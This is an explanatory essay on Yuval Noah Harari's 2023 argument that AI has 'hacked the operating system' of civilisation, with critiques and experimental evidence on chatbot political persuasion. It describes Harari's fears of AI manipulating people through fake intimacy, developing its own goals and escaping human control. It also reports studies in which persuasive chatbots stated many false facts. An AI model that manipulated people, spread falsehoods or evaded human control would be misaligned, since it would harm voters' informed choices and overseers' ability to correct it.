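# Harari's 2023 argument that AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation

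## What did Harari argue in April 2023, and how did it spread?

In late April 2023 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that artificial intelligence had "hacked the operating system" of human civilisation. He made the argument in an essay for The Economist and, a day later, in a speech in Montreux, Switzerland. By "operating system" he meant language, which people use to create and maintain laws, money, religions and nations. In his view, a machine that has mastered language can threaten a civilisation without having a robot body or being conscious.

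Harari began as a historian of the Middle Ages and of war, and has taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became well known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, and in 2019 co-founded Sapienship, a company for education and entertainment projects, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*. His books have sold more than 50 million copies in 65 languages, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari*, and that large readership presumably helped the argument spread.

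### Shared fictions

The 2023 argument grows out of the central idea of *Sapiens*, that humans cooperate in very large groups because they believe the same stories. In *What Makes Humans Different?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview from around the book's American release, Harari said that other animals use communication to describe reality, while humans use it "to create new realities". His standard example is money. A dollar bill has value only in people's collective imagination, but because everybody believes in it, two strangers with nothing else in common can trade. Harari uses "fiction" here to mean something that exists because many people believe the same story about it, not a lie, and calling the dollar a fiction does not make it worth any less.

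Harari cares about these fictions because they let people cooperate on a large scale. He told the magazine that he buys 99 percent of what he needs from strangers. In a TED talk that The Singju Post transcribed, he remarked that no chimpanzee travels to a distant band to lecture about bananas, and added that the horrible things humans have done to one another also depend on large-scale cooperation. He defines religion broadly, as any system of norms founded on a belief in superhuman laws (he counts communism), and he thinks social order is impossible without something of the kind. That helps to explain why machine-written scripture is so close to the centre of the 2023 essay, even though it can sound like the essay's most eccentric worry.

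In *Sapiens* humans write all the stories. The 2023 argument begins from the thought that this may be about to change.

### The weeks before the essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in late November 2022. A large language model learns to produce language from vast amounts of text. OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, named Harari among the signatories but cautioned that TIME could not verify every name on the list.

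On 24 March Harari published an essay in The New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. The essay already used most of the vocabulary of his April argument. "Language is the operating system of human culture," the three wrote, in a passage that *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023) reproduced the next day. They added that by mastering language, AI was seizing a master key to everything "from bank vaults to holy sepulchers". They thought that by 2028 humans might no longer run the US presidential race.

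The Times essay also claimed that humanity had already lost its "first contact" with AI, through the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and that GPT-4 and similar models were the second contact. Mollman (2023) reported this the same day in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*. Harari and his co-authors asked world leaders to gain time but, as Mollman noted, offered no specific ideas on regulation, though Harari did so five weeks later.

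### The Economist essay, step by step

The Economist published the essay on 28 April 2023, according to Pierre Lemieux, who wrote an early reply for the economics site Econlib. The Israeli news site Ynet reprinted the full text under the title *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*.

1. Institutions consist of language. Human rights do not sit in anyone's DNA; people made them by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90% of money is not even banknotes, only digital information, and its value comes from the stories that bankers, finance ministers and "cryptocurrency gurus" tell about it.
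2. AI can now generate and manipulate language, in a broad sense that takes in sounds and images as well as words. Harari asks what will happen once it does this better than the average human.
3. A system with that ability can reshape institutions, and it needs neither a body nor feelings to do so. Earlier fears were about machines that kill, enslave or replace people by physical means.
4. Democratic debate, personal intimacy and culture as a whole all run on language, so all of them are exposed.
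5. Governments can still regulate AI, but they must hurry. Nuclear weapons cannot invent more powerful nuclear weapons, whereas AI can make more powerful AI.

The second step of the argument changed overnight. In the essay, Harari asks the reader to imagine a future in which AI outdoes the average person. In Montreux, he stated as fact that AI was already, in April 2023, gaining mastery of language at a level that "surpasses the average human ability". The rest of the argument can start from either version, but only the spoken claim could be checked at the time.

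Harari describes democracy as a conversation and thinks AI can ruin it by taking part. Someone who argues online about abortion or the invasion of Ukraine may be talking to a bot. Trying to change the bot's declared opinions is a waste of time, but the bot can refine its messages until one persuades the person. He told readers to forget about schoolchildren's essays and imagine the 2024 American presidential race with AI tools that mass-produce political content, fake news stories and "scriptures for new cults". Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, had already treated anonymous online posts as a sacred text, though as far as Harari knew, humans had written all of those posts and bots had only helped to spread them. He observed that religions have always claimed a non-human source for their holy books, and said that this might soon be true of one of them.

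Harari warned that personal relationships were at risk from "fake intimacy", a person's emotional attachment to an AI that has no feelings of its own. His example was Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after he publicly called a chatbot sentient. Harari expected the battle for attention on social media to be followed by one for intimacy. He considers intimacy the most efficient weapon in politics, since people who have grown fond of a chatbot may let it influence their votes and purchases. Even people who form no such bond may come to rely on a single AI adviser, an "oracle" that replaces search engines, newspapers and advertisements, and Harari wrote that it was no wonder Google was terrified.

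Harari's largest claim was that AI might end human history, or more precisely "its human-dominated part". He defines history as the interaction between biology and culture. People need food and sex, for example, and religions and laws shape how they get them. If AI takes over producing religions and laws, events will continue but humans will no longer direct them, even if nobody dies. The claim rests on a distinction between a tool, which only carries out or spreads what humans decide, and an agent, which makes decisions and produces new ideas by itself. Printing presses and radio sets were tools, but Harari holds that AI "can create completely new ideas, completely new culture". He expected it to imitate human models at first and then move further from them each year, until people were living "inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

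Harari then illustrates his warning with three old images. René Descartes, in the 17th century, feared that a malicious demon was inventing everything he saw and heard. Plato described prisoners chained in a cave who take the shadows on the wall for reality. Hindu and Buddhist sages taught that people live inside Maya, a world of illusions. In each case the victims cannot detect the deception from the inside, and Harari feared that AI could likewise trap people behind a "curtain of illusions" that they could not tear away or even notice. By his own theory, however, humans have always lived among fictions. He addressed this difficulty more directly in the speech, where he described culture as a cocoon that other humans had always woven. He is alarmed that AI, rather than humans, may now create that culture.

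### What the Montreux speech added

Harari spoke on 29 April at the Frontiers Forum, a conference held by the scientific publisher Frontiers and devoted mainly to climate and health. Much of the talk, which circulates in transcript as *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), follows the essay almost sentence by sentence. But he tailored the opening to an ecological audience, saying that the Earth had held only organic life for four billion years and might soon hold the first inorganic life forms, "or at the very least" inorganic agents.

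He then argued that AI can endanger humanity without becoming conscious or learning to move around the physical world, though films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* assume it must first do both. Harari granted that AI in April 2023 was far from either point. He saw no evidence of "even a shred of consciousness" in ChatGPT, and self-driving cars kept missing their deadlines. But prophets, poets and politicians, he said, have controlled people with words for thousands of years without putting chips in their brains. An AI that can do the same "can get humans to pull the trigger" and has no need for killer robots.

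Harari offered social media as "a small taste of things to come" to listeners who found this far-fetched. The AI behind the feeds was primitive and only selected the human-made content that would hold the most attention. He thought this was enough to polarise societies, harm mental health and leave Americans unable to agree on who had won their last election. He cited no studies, and his claim that social media caused these harms is much stronger than the observation that polarisation and social media grew together.

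Harari also explained his urgency better in the speech than in the essay. He argued that democracies regulate things by talking about them, so if AI wrecks public conversation first, they can no longer regulate it democratically, and only an authoritarian government could still act. He gave this answer to people who feared that a slowdown would give dictatorships the advantage. Chaos hurts open societies most, he said, because autocrats can contain it more easily.

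The essay had ended with a note that a human had written the text, followed by the joke "Or has it?" In Montreux, Harari used his own speech to demonstrate this doubt. He told the audience that his story had probably moved them and might lead some of them to act. He promised that he had written the words himself with a few human helpers, although AI had helped to make the images. He then asked whether they could be absolutely sure of this, and said that a year earlier they could have been.

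Harari clarified his argument in two answers to audience questions. A philosopher asked why he called AI "alien" rather than "artificial". Harari replied that "artificial" had become wishful thinking because it implies that humans still control AI, whereas the systems increasingly learn by themselves and their own developers cannot say what they can do. He did not mean that AI is necessarily evil. Another questioner asked whether artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches human ability in all areas, might already exist in secret. Harari thought this very unlikely and beside the point, since AI could threaten the foundations of civilisation without reaching that level.

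### The proposals

Harari wanted companies to put powerful AI tools through rigorous safety checks before releasing them to the public, just as drug trials check for short-term and long-term side effects. He called for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration to enforce these checks, and wrote that "we need it yesterday". The first rule he would pass would legally require an AI to disclose that it is an AI. If someone cannot tell whether they are talking to a human, he wrote, "that's the end of democracy".

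In Montreux he went further and said that governments must immediately ban the public release of "any more revolutionary AI tools" until they are safe. Research could continue, just as laboratories may study viruses without releasing them. The signatories of the letter he had signed a month before wanted to pause the training of stronger models for a fixed period, while Harari would have let training continue and blocked public release for as long as safety required. He told the audience that the European Union or the United States could adopt a disclosure rule alone, without a global treaty. He also saw no conflict with free speech, since "bots don't have freedom of expression".

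### Circulation

Harari posted the speech on his YouTube channel on 14 May 2023 as *AI and the future of humanity* (2023). About a year later a third-party listing, *ai and the future of humanity*, gave it 2.3 million plays, which is at best a rough floor because the number is old and does not come from YouTube itself. The organisers' figures are much bigger but much less useful, because they cover a three-day event at which Jane Goodall, Al Gore and Ban Ki-moon also spoke, rather than Harari's talk alone. *Frontiers Forum Live 2023* (2023) reports that the conference appeared in more than 800 news outlets across 43 countries. On its *Press office* page, Frontiers claims an "outreach" of 1.6 billion, along with some 500 guests in the hall and a few thousand online.

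The essay spread through reprints, including in Ynet and the South African Sunday Times, which ran it on 11 June under the headline *Watch out humans — AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation* (2023). Replies had begun by the first week of May, when readers were commenting on Lemieux's piece for Econlib. He judged the argument more sophisticated than "the usual Luddite scare" but thought state control of AI would be more dangerous than leaving it free. One of his readers objected that political content had never been in short supply and that "attention is scarce, not text". The essay's headline also spread separately, for instance to the arts magazine Artlink, where *The mind’s semblance* quotes it.

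Harari also defended the argument in person. In May he debated the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The UN's telecommunications agency announced him as a remote keynote speaker for its AI summit in July, according to Bustos Iliescu's *What would you ask Yuval Harari if you could meet him?*. In September he debated Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in a video filmed in London with The Economist. A mirror of the video page, *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), shows 857,229 views.

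These numbers measure the argument's reach, but there is almost no record of its influence. No poll tracked what viewers believed before and after, and these accounts identify no legislator or company that acted because of the essay or the speech. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from the hall in Montreux, where the moderator, Vivienne Parry, asked who had found the talk scary and remarked that "an awful lot of very clever people" had. Harari has largely kept to the argument. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he again told his audience that AI is an agent, not just a tool, and that its mastery of language is the core of the threat.

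## Is language civilisation's operating system, and is AI an agent or a tool?

Harari makes two independent claims. The first is that language runs civilisation much as an operating system runs a computer, so a machine that masters language gains access to everything else. The second is that AI, unlike any earlier invention, is an agent. The second claim has held up much better than the first.

### What "hacked" asserts

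Hacking a computer means getting into it without permission and making it do things its owner does not want. In the opening paragraph of *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, Harari writes that AI has gained remarkable abilities with language and has "thereby" hacked the system. The Economist's headline also puts the hack in the past tense. On Harari's wording, the hack consists of acquiring a skill, and he does not name a bank, parliament or church that had done anything differently as a result.

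Almost everything after that paragraph is conditional. AI "could" form intimate relationships, people "may" come to use an oracle, and they "might" find themselves behind the curtain of illusions. Near the end, Harari even writes about the hack as if it were still to come: "When AI hacks language, it could destroy our ability to have meaningful conversations." A charitable reader can take him to mean that AI had become able to hack language but had not yet done so. That claim about ability was defensible in April 2023, but most people who saw only the headline probably took it to mean that AI had already taken control, which was false.

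Harari has since used "hack" in another sense. In May 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein asked him what he meant by AI hacking "us". Harari answered that algorithms learn people's emotional and social weaknesses and use them for manipulation, according to the transcript, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026). His example was someone who spends an hour or two on Instagram and then wonders why. This may well be true, but a feed can do it without writing any text, so it doesn't support the idea that fluent language gives AI access to law and money.

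### What a dollar needs besides a story

A computer runs any valid command from an account with the right permissions, and nobody has to believe the command. In a society, a sentence takes effect only when other people act on it, and they usually care a good deal about who is speaking.

Money is Harari's favourite example, and in an interview with the IMF (2024) he described a stranger who gives bread for banknotes. Suppose a language model writes a better story for a new currency than any finance minister has told for the dollar. A baker who finds the story convincing still has little reason to accept the new notes unless the miller will take them as payment, and the miller will take them only if the farmer will. Each of them decides based on what they expect the others to do, and persuading readers one at a time does not settle those expectations, however eloquent the text.

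The dollar also has support that does not depend on anyone finding a story attractive. The US government demands taxes in dollars, so even taxpayers who think the dollar is nonsense need some. Courts order debtors to pay in dollars and can seize the property of those who refuse.

Harari names Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who got rich on stories. He is right that storytelling took them a very long way, but their cases show its limits just as well. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within days once enough customers asked for their money back, and all three were convicted of fraud.

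The gap is wider still for law. In Montreux Harari listed drafting bills among AI's new abilities, and in the essay he imagined AI writing laws. But a bill has no legal force unless a legislature passes it. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch, he argued that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system. A legal system also has votes, judges and prisons, however, and its rules of procedure determine whose words are binding.

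Harari has two ways around this difficulty. AI might persuade the people who hold the powers, although persuading large numbers of people has turned out to be hard. Or people might hand the powers over. Harari described this second route in a 2024 interview with Noema magazine, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, where he said that AIs in banks will decide who gets a loan, and others will decide who gets a job or a university place and whom an army bombs. This is the more plausible danger, but it has little to do with the mastery of language, because a bank can let a credit-scoring model decide who gets a loan whether or not the model is eloquent.

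By 2026 Harari himself put the turning point at legal personhood. He told Klein that once a country recognises AIs as legal persons, able to open bank accounts and manage companies, "this is the moment you really lose control", and he called for a law against it. He added that AIs already function as persons on social media, since almost nobody is liable for what a bot posts. But if people lose control when a legislature grants AIs legal status, they did not lose it when chatbots became fluent. "Hacked" is also an odd word for this, because it implies unauthorised access and the legislature would be granting the access itself.

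### Songs and scriptures

In Montreux Harari predicted that within a few years AI could eat the whole of human culture and start "gushing out a flood of new cultural creations". This is already happening in music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) describes a blind test in which 97% of participants could not tell two AI songs from one human song. Harari had also asked what would happen once AI composed melodies better than the average human, and in recorded music that point may not be far off.

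Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) reports that up to 85% of AI-music streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they did not come from real listeners.

Taste is only part of the explanation, because Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. The Star notes that AI-generated bands collect millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how the music was made. So we can't tell from the Deezer figures what people would listen to if nobody filtered the supply. The figures do show that AI can produce half of the new songs and get almost none of the audience, and that a single company can help keep that audience small by detecting AI tracks and not recommending them.

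Harari's forecast about scripture is harder to fulfil, because a text becomes scripture only when people revere it. Machines can supply the text. Followers of what journalists call Spiralism share mystical writings that chatbots composed during long conversations with them. In early 2026 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for them, composed a religion with its own holy verses. The number of people who revere either set of texts is unknown. The Moltbook religion is especially weak evidence of human faith, since AI agents also posted the professions of belief, and the people who ran those agents could tell them what to post. Harari's model for a machine-made cult was QAnon, which he said in Montreux had millions of followers. Nothing suggests that either Spiralism or the Moltbook religion has a following close to that size.

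At Davos, Harari raised a possibility that does not require a new cult. He said Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and asked what happens to such a religion when the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI. Such a religion already has believers who revere the text, but they might not accept a ruling just because the AI behind it had read everything, since religious communities have never chosen their authorities on knowledge of the text alone.

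### The knife that decides

The claim that AI is an agent does not depend on any of this, since AI could be an agent even if nobody listened to its songs. Harari defends the claim mostly by contrasting AI with older inventions, and he has expanded the contrast with nuclear weapons over time. In the essay and the speech of April 2023, he stressed that a bomb cannot invent a stronger bomb.

 

In a May 2023 video debate with Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Meta, Harari added that a bomb cannot decide how anyone uses it, whereas AI can make decisions about how to use AI. Grallet and Pons (2023) published the debate for the French magazine Le Point as *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*.

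In that debate Harari still called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". By 2024 he was telling Noema that AI is not a tool at all. He drew the line most clearly with the example of a coffee machine, in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post. A machine that makes coffee in a pre-programmed way is merely automatic. It becomes AI if it has studied a customer for weeks, predicts that the customer wants an espresso and makes one before anyone presses a button. It is "really" AI if it then offers a drink of its own invention, which he named Bestpresso. This test answers the objection that landmines and thermostats also act without a human decision at the moment of acting, since neither learns or invents anything.

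When the interviewers asked whether people might give up their decision-making power to machines, LeCun said that machines already make most decisions, but unimportant ones, such as the order of search results. He compared algorithms to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill, and said that users always determine what algorithms do because algorithms adapt to what users want. Harari answered that a knife cannot decide whether to kill someone or save a life in surgery. Digital Watch reports that he condensed this reply at Davos in January 2026, calling AI a knife that decides for itself whether to chop salad or kill someone.

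Harari wins the exchange about the knife, partly because LeCun had just conceded that machines make decisions. LeCun even expected future machines to plan, set goals and have something like emotions, which is more than Harari's argument requires. They disagreed mainly about who chooses the goals and whether people can correct mistakes. As evidence, Harari cited Facebook's algorithm, which he said had the goal of increasing traffic and discovered by itself that hate increases engagement. LeCun replied that this described Facebook around 2015 and that the company had since completely changed its ranking system. If both are right, people chose the goal, the algorithm chose how to pursue it, and people later changed the algorithm. Harari also predicted, and repeated to Klein, that AIs will develop goals of their own, but the Facebook case does not establish that.

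Harari's claim that AI can create new ideas has held up very well. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One concerns linear programming, which means finding the largest value of *c·x* when *x* must satisfy a list of linear constraints, *Ax ≤ b*. The AI found an efficient algorithm for this whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers in *A*, *b* and *c* have. The AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The points that satisfy such constraints form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, and the conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two of its corners. The AI's disproof was verified with the proof checker Lean.

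These are new ideas by any ordinary standard, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only rearranges what people have already written. But Harari was worried about a different kind of novelty, such as new currencies and religions, which depend on people believing in them in a way that the correctness of a proof does not. Mathematicians had also posed both problems, so here too AI found the means to an end that people had chosen.

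### Who is responsible?

Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* objects that Harari confuses a tool with its users. ChatGPT produces nothing until someone prompts it, and the quality of the prompt shapes the answer. Given only "The sky is", it adds "blue", but when told to complete the sentence, it also says that the sky is dark at night. On this view, the chatbot mirrors human language, and calling it a hacker ignores the people who build it, release it and tell it what to do.

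Part of this objection does not apply to Harari, who had said plainly that ChatGPT shows no sign of consciousness. The point about prompts is also weaker now. Dialektika qualified its claim that AI was not autonomous with "at least not now", and by late 2026 AI agents often complete software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone still gives the first instruction but no longer chooses each step and may not know what the steps were.

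The point about responsibility has held up much better. Harari often compares AIs to a wave of immigrants arriving at the speed of light. Klein pointed out that human immigrants come for a better life, whereas the most powerful people in society are bringing AI in, for profit or to get ahead of China. "Exactly," Harari replied. He also said that AI companies want their systems treated as persons because it would free the companies from liability. That is very close to Dialektika's complaint, and it gives Harari a reason to be careful with his own vocabulary, because describing AI as an agent that makes its own decisions could help a company's defence in court.

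### An alien, or another market?

In Montreux, the philosopher Françoise Baylis asked Harari what he meant to convey by calling AI "alien", since the word suggests a life form as well as something foreign. Besides his point about lost control, Harari addressed whether AI is alive. He said that plants and fungi are alive without being conscious and that AI is getting very close to the same state, although where to draw the line is partly a choice of words. He also claimed that nobody knows how to pull the plug any more, which was a wild exaggeration about the chatbots of 2023, since their makers could switch them off.

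In 2024 Harari gave Noema a different definition of "alien", saying that AI thinks and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. The two meanings need different evidence, because how closely a system resembles a human brain doesn't determine whether people can control it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI is so unfamiliar. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) starts from an internet joke that depicts language models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. "We've lived among shoggoths for centuries," they wrote, giving the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy as examples (quoted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*).

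Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains the comparison at greater length. A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, but not how anyone mines it. The price condenses more knowledge than any one person could hold. Bureaucratic categories similarly condense the lives of citizens, and language models condense the enormous body of text that people have written. All of these systems can look monstrous to the people subject to them, and none, Farrell argues, is "capable of making choices on their own behalf". If he is right, people met their first alien intelligence around the time of the industrial revolution, and what looks alien in a chatbot is human writing in an unfamiliar form.

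A reader of Language Log objected that markets would vanish if humanity did, while the AI that people fear would not. Harari addressed a related point in 2026, when Klein suggested that AI is more like a market than an entity. He called this "absolutely true" but added that "humans were always a limit on markets", because nothing else could make the decisions. Even Microsoft's decisions, he argued, are ultimately made by people. He said AI could remove that limit and build a financial system that no human understands. People would then be like horses at a sale, which see a shiny disc change hands but don't understand what it means.

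This is the best reply available to Farrell and Shalizi, and it identifies a real difference, but Harari's own example weakens it. He cited collateralised debt obligations, complicated securities that almost nobody understood before the financial crash. Humans made all the decisions involved, yet their presence did not usefully limit the system. With AI, the last few people who do understand such systems might disappear too. Farrell similarly worried that, in government offices, tracing why a language model produced its answer is far harder than following the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision.

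### Harari's method

Other critics object to how Harari argues. In *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, the historian Immerwahr (2024) reviewed *Nexus*, Harari's 2024 book on information networks. He called Harari "Silicon Valley's ideal of what a chatbot should be", because Harari raids libraries, finds patterns and reduces history to bullet points. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* says the book passes over inconvenient details and slants its argument against human agency. The historian Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, calls its scholarship shallow.

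Harari could be right about AI even if he is a careless historian, and the mathematical results of November 2026 do not depend on his knowledge of the Roman Republic. The criticism matters more where he uses history as evidence. For example, he told Le Point that Donald Trump was elected partly because of Facebook's algorithms, but offered nothing to support the claim.

Immerwahr also criticised Harari for offering no specific solutions and for not actively opposing AI development, and suggested antitrust legislation and stricter regulation, according to an abstract of the print version, The Atlantic's *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). The first criticism is unfair to the 2023 essay, which proposed a disclosure rule and a safety regulator. Harari's proposal to Klein, a ban on AI personhood, is more specific. He likes it partly because companies that lobbied against it would have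 to explain themselves in public, but it would not reduce their size or market power.

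## Has AI damaged democratic debate, and would Harari's rules protect it?

Harari warned in 2023 that AI could flood the 2024 US presidential race with political content, and that bots not identified as AI could win over people whose own arguments would have no effect on the bots. He forecast that public conversation would then collapse, causing democracy to collapse too.

The flood of AI-generated content in 2024 had little effect that anyone could find. But chatbots did prove persuasive, and by 2026 they were beating champion debaters. Harari's rule that an AI must disclose that it is an AI would barely make them less persuasive, though there is another good reason to want the rule.

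The collapse of public conversation is the hardest part of the forecast to test, because Harari thought it had already begun. In the May 2023 debate that Grallet and Pons published, he said that "the democratic conversation is collapsing" and that the problem was older than the new AI tools. Yann LeCun wondered whether the disagreement was new or whether communication technology had only made it easier to see. Americans could not agree on who won the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed, so a similar quarrel today is little evidence of what chatbots have done. Researchers can measure votes and opinions, though these are narrower than public conversation as a whole.

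### The 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from those elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted. Politicians who were willing to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI did.

Their main reason is that mass persuasion is very hard with any tool. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet good studies keep finding that political advertising does very little. One analysis they cite combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election,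 and this changed neither turnout nor how people felt about the candidates. Making political material cheaper doesn't overcome voters' party loyalties, which often go back to their youth, or the fact that they already see more of it than they can take in.

This is strong evidence against the flood, but weaker evidence about AI in general. Simon and Altay point to the limited use of AI to target voters as well as its limited effectiveness, and that use could grow. Their review also predates the US midterms of November 2026, when campaigns had far better models. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can also answer a voter's objections.

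### Arguing with a machine

Two large studies of such conversations appeared in December 2025. For the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election and had each chat with a bot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump.

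The same experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, before their countries' 2025 elections, moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports a double-digit shift in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Chatbots probably have the most effect on people who are undecided, and by late 2024 few Americans were undecided about Trump. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

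For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Harari's warning didn't distinguish mass-produced text from bots that talk back, but the bots are the more serious problem.

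The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. No other strategy did as well, including storytelling, which fits a little poorly with Harari's theory that stories hold civilisation together. Many of the facts were wrong. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make facts up did not make it more convincing. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a bot pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

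In May 2023 Harari worried about AI agents that could hold a conversation "better than any human being". AI can now do this when the aim is to persuade by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

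The AI was also better than people at persuading participants to give away real money. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

But the effects mostly wore off. When the researchers followed up with participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

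### Does AI hone its messages?

Harari said in Montreux that the longer someone talked to a bot, the better it would get to know them and "hone its messages" to shift their views. Several teams have tested something close to this and found that knowledge of the person adds very little to a bot's persuasiveness.

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models what a participant thought about the issue and why. In some versions they also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that GPT-4's tailored messages worked no better than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of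 political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from either tailoring or interaction. Their result on interaction conflicts with the much larger British study.

Harari was right that AI would become very persuasive but, on this evidence, mostly wrong about how. A political bot can be effective while telling everyone much the same thing, as long as it tells them a lot. His account could still be defended, because these models had only a few facts about each person and a few minutes to use them. None of the experiments tested a bot that had interacted with the same person for months.

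### From the experiment to the ballot box

A bot that moves paid volunteers by several points need not move an electorate, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Rand said that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Suppose that one American voter in twenty has such a conversation during a campaign, which is generous. The share of all voters who change their intention is then

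1/20 × 1/25 = 1/500, or 0.2%.

Much of that would fade if the conversation took place months before the vote, and the other side's bots would cancel some of the rest. But Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by less than a quarter of a percentage point. An effect this small could decide a very close election, as a good advertising campaign might, but it would come nowhere near ending democracy.

The one in twenty is the weakest number in the calculation. In May 2023 a reader of Lemieux's piece on Econlib asked how a bot would start a conversation with him, since he didn't answer calls from unknown numbers. Another reader replied that plenty of people answer "wrong number" texts from scammers and keep talking long enough to lose their savings. Both have a point, but conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people aren't looking for a policy argument that long. Rand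 also says it is hard to get people to engage. The obvious way to do it is through a chatbot they already consult about other things.

People who feel warmer towards a candidate also do not always vote for them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the political scientist Lisa Argyle, who said of the American experiment that the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but "doesn't change your view of your own candidate".

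### LeCun's two answers

LeCun thought many predictions of this kind ignore how people adapt. He mentioned a study by colleagues at New York University in which the people who clicked on outrageous clickbait were mostly around 65. Younger people, he said, have always had the internet and take what they read there "with a huge grain of salt".

So far there is little sign that people become more sceptical when they are told more falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05). Experience might still help a little, since research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, reported by Science News, suggests that people who know more about how AI works are harder for it to persuade.

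LeCun also called for openness. He considered ChatGPT potentially dangerous because it was closed, so researchers could not study it. He wanted future systems to resemble Wikipedia, with many people contributing to them and checking them, and no single company controlling any of them.

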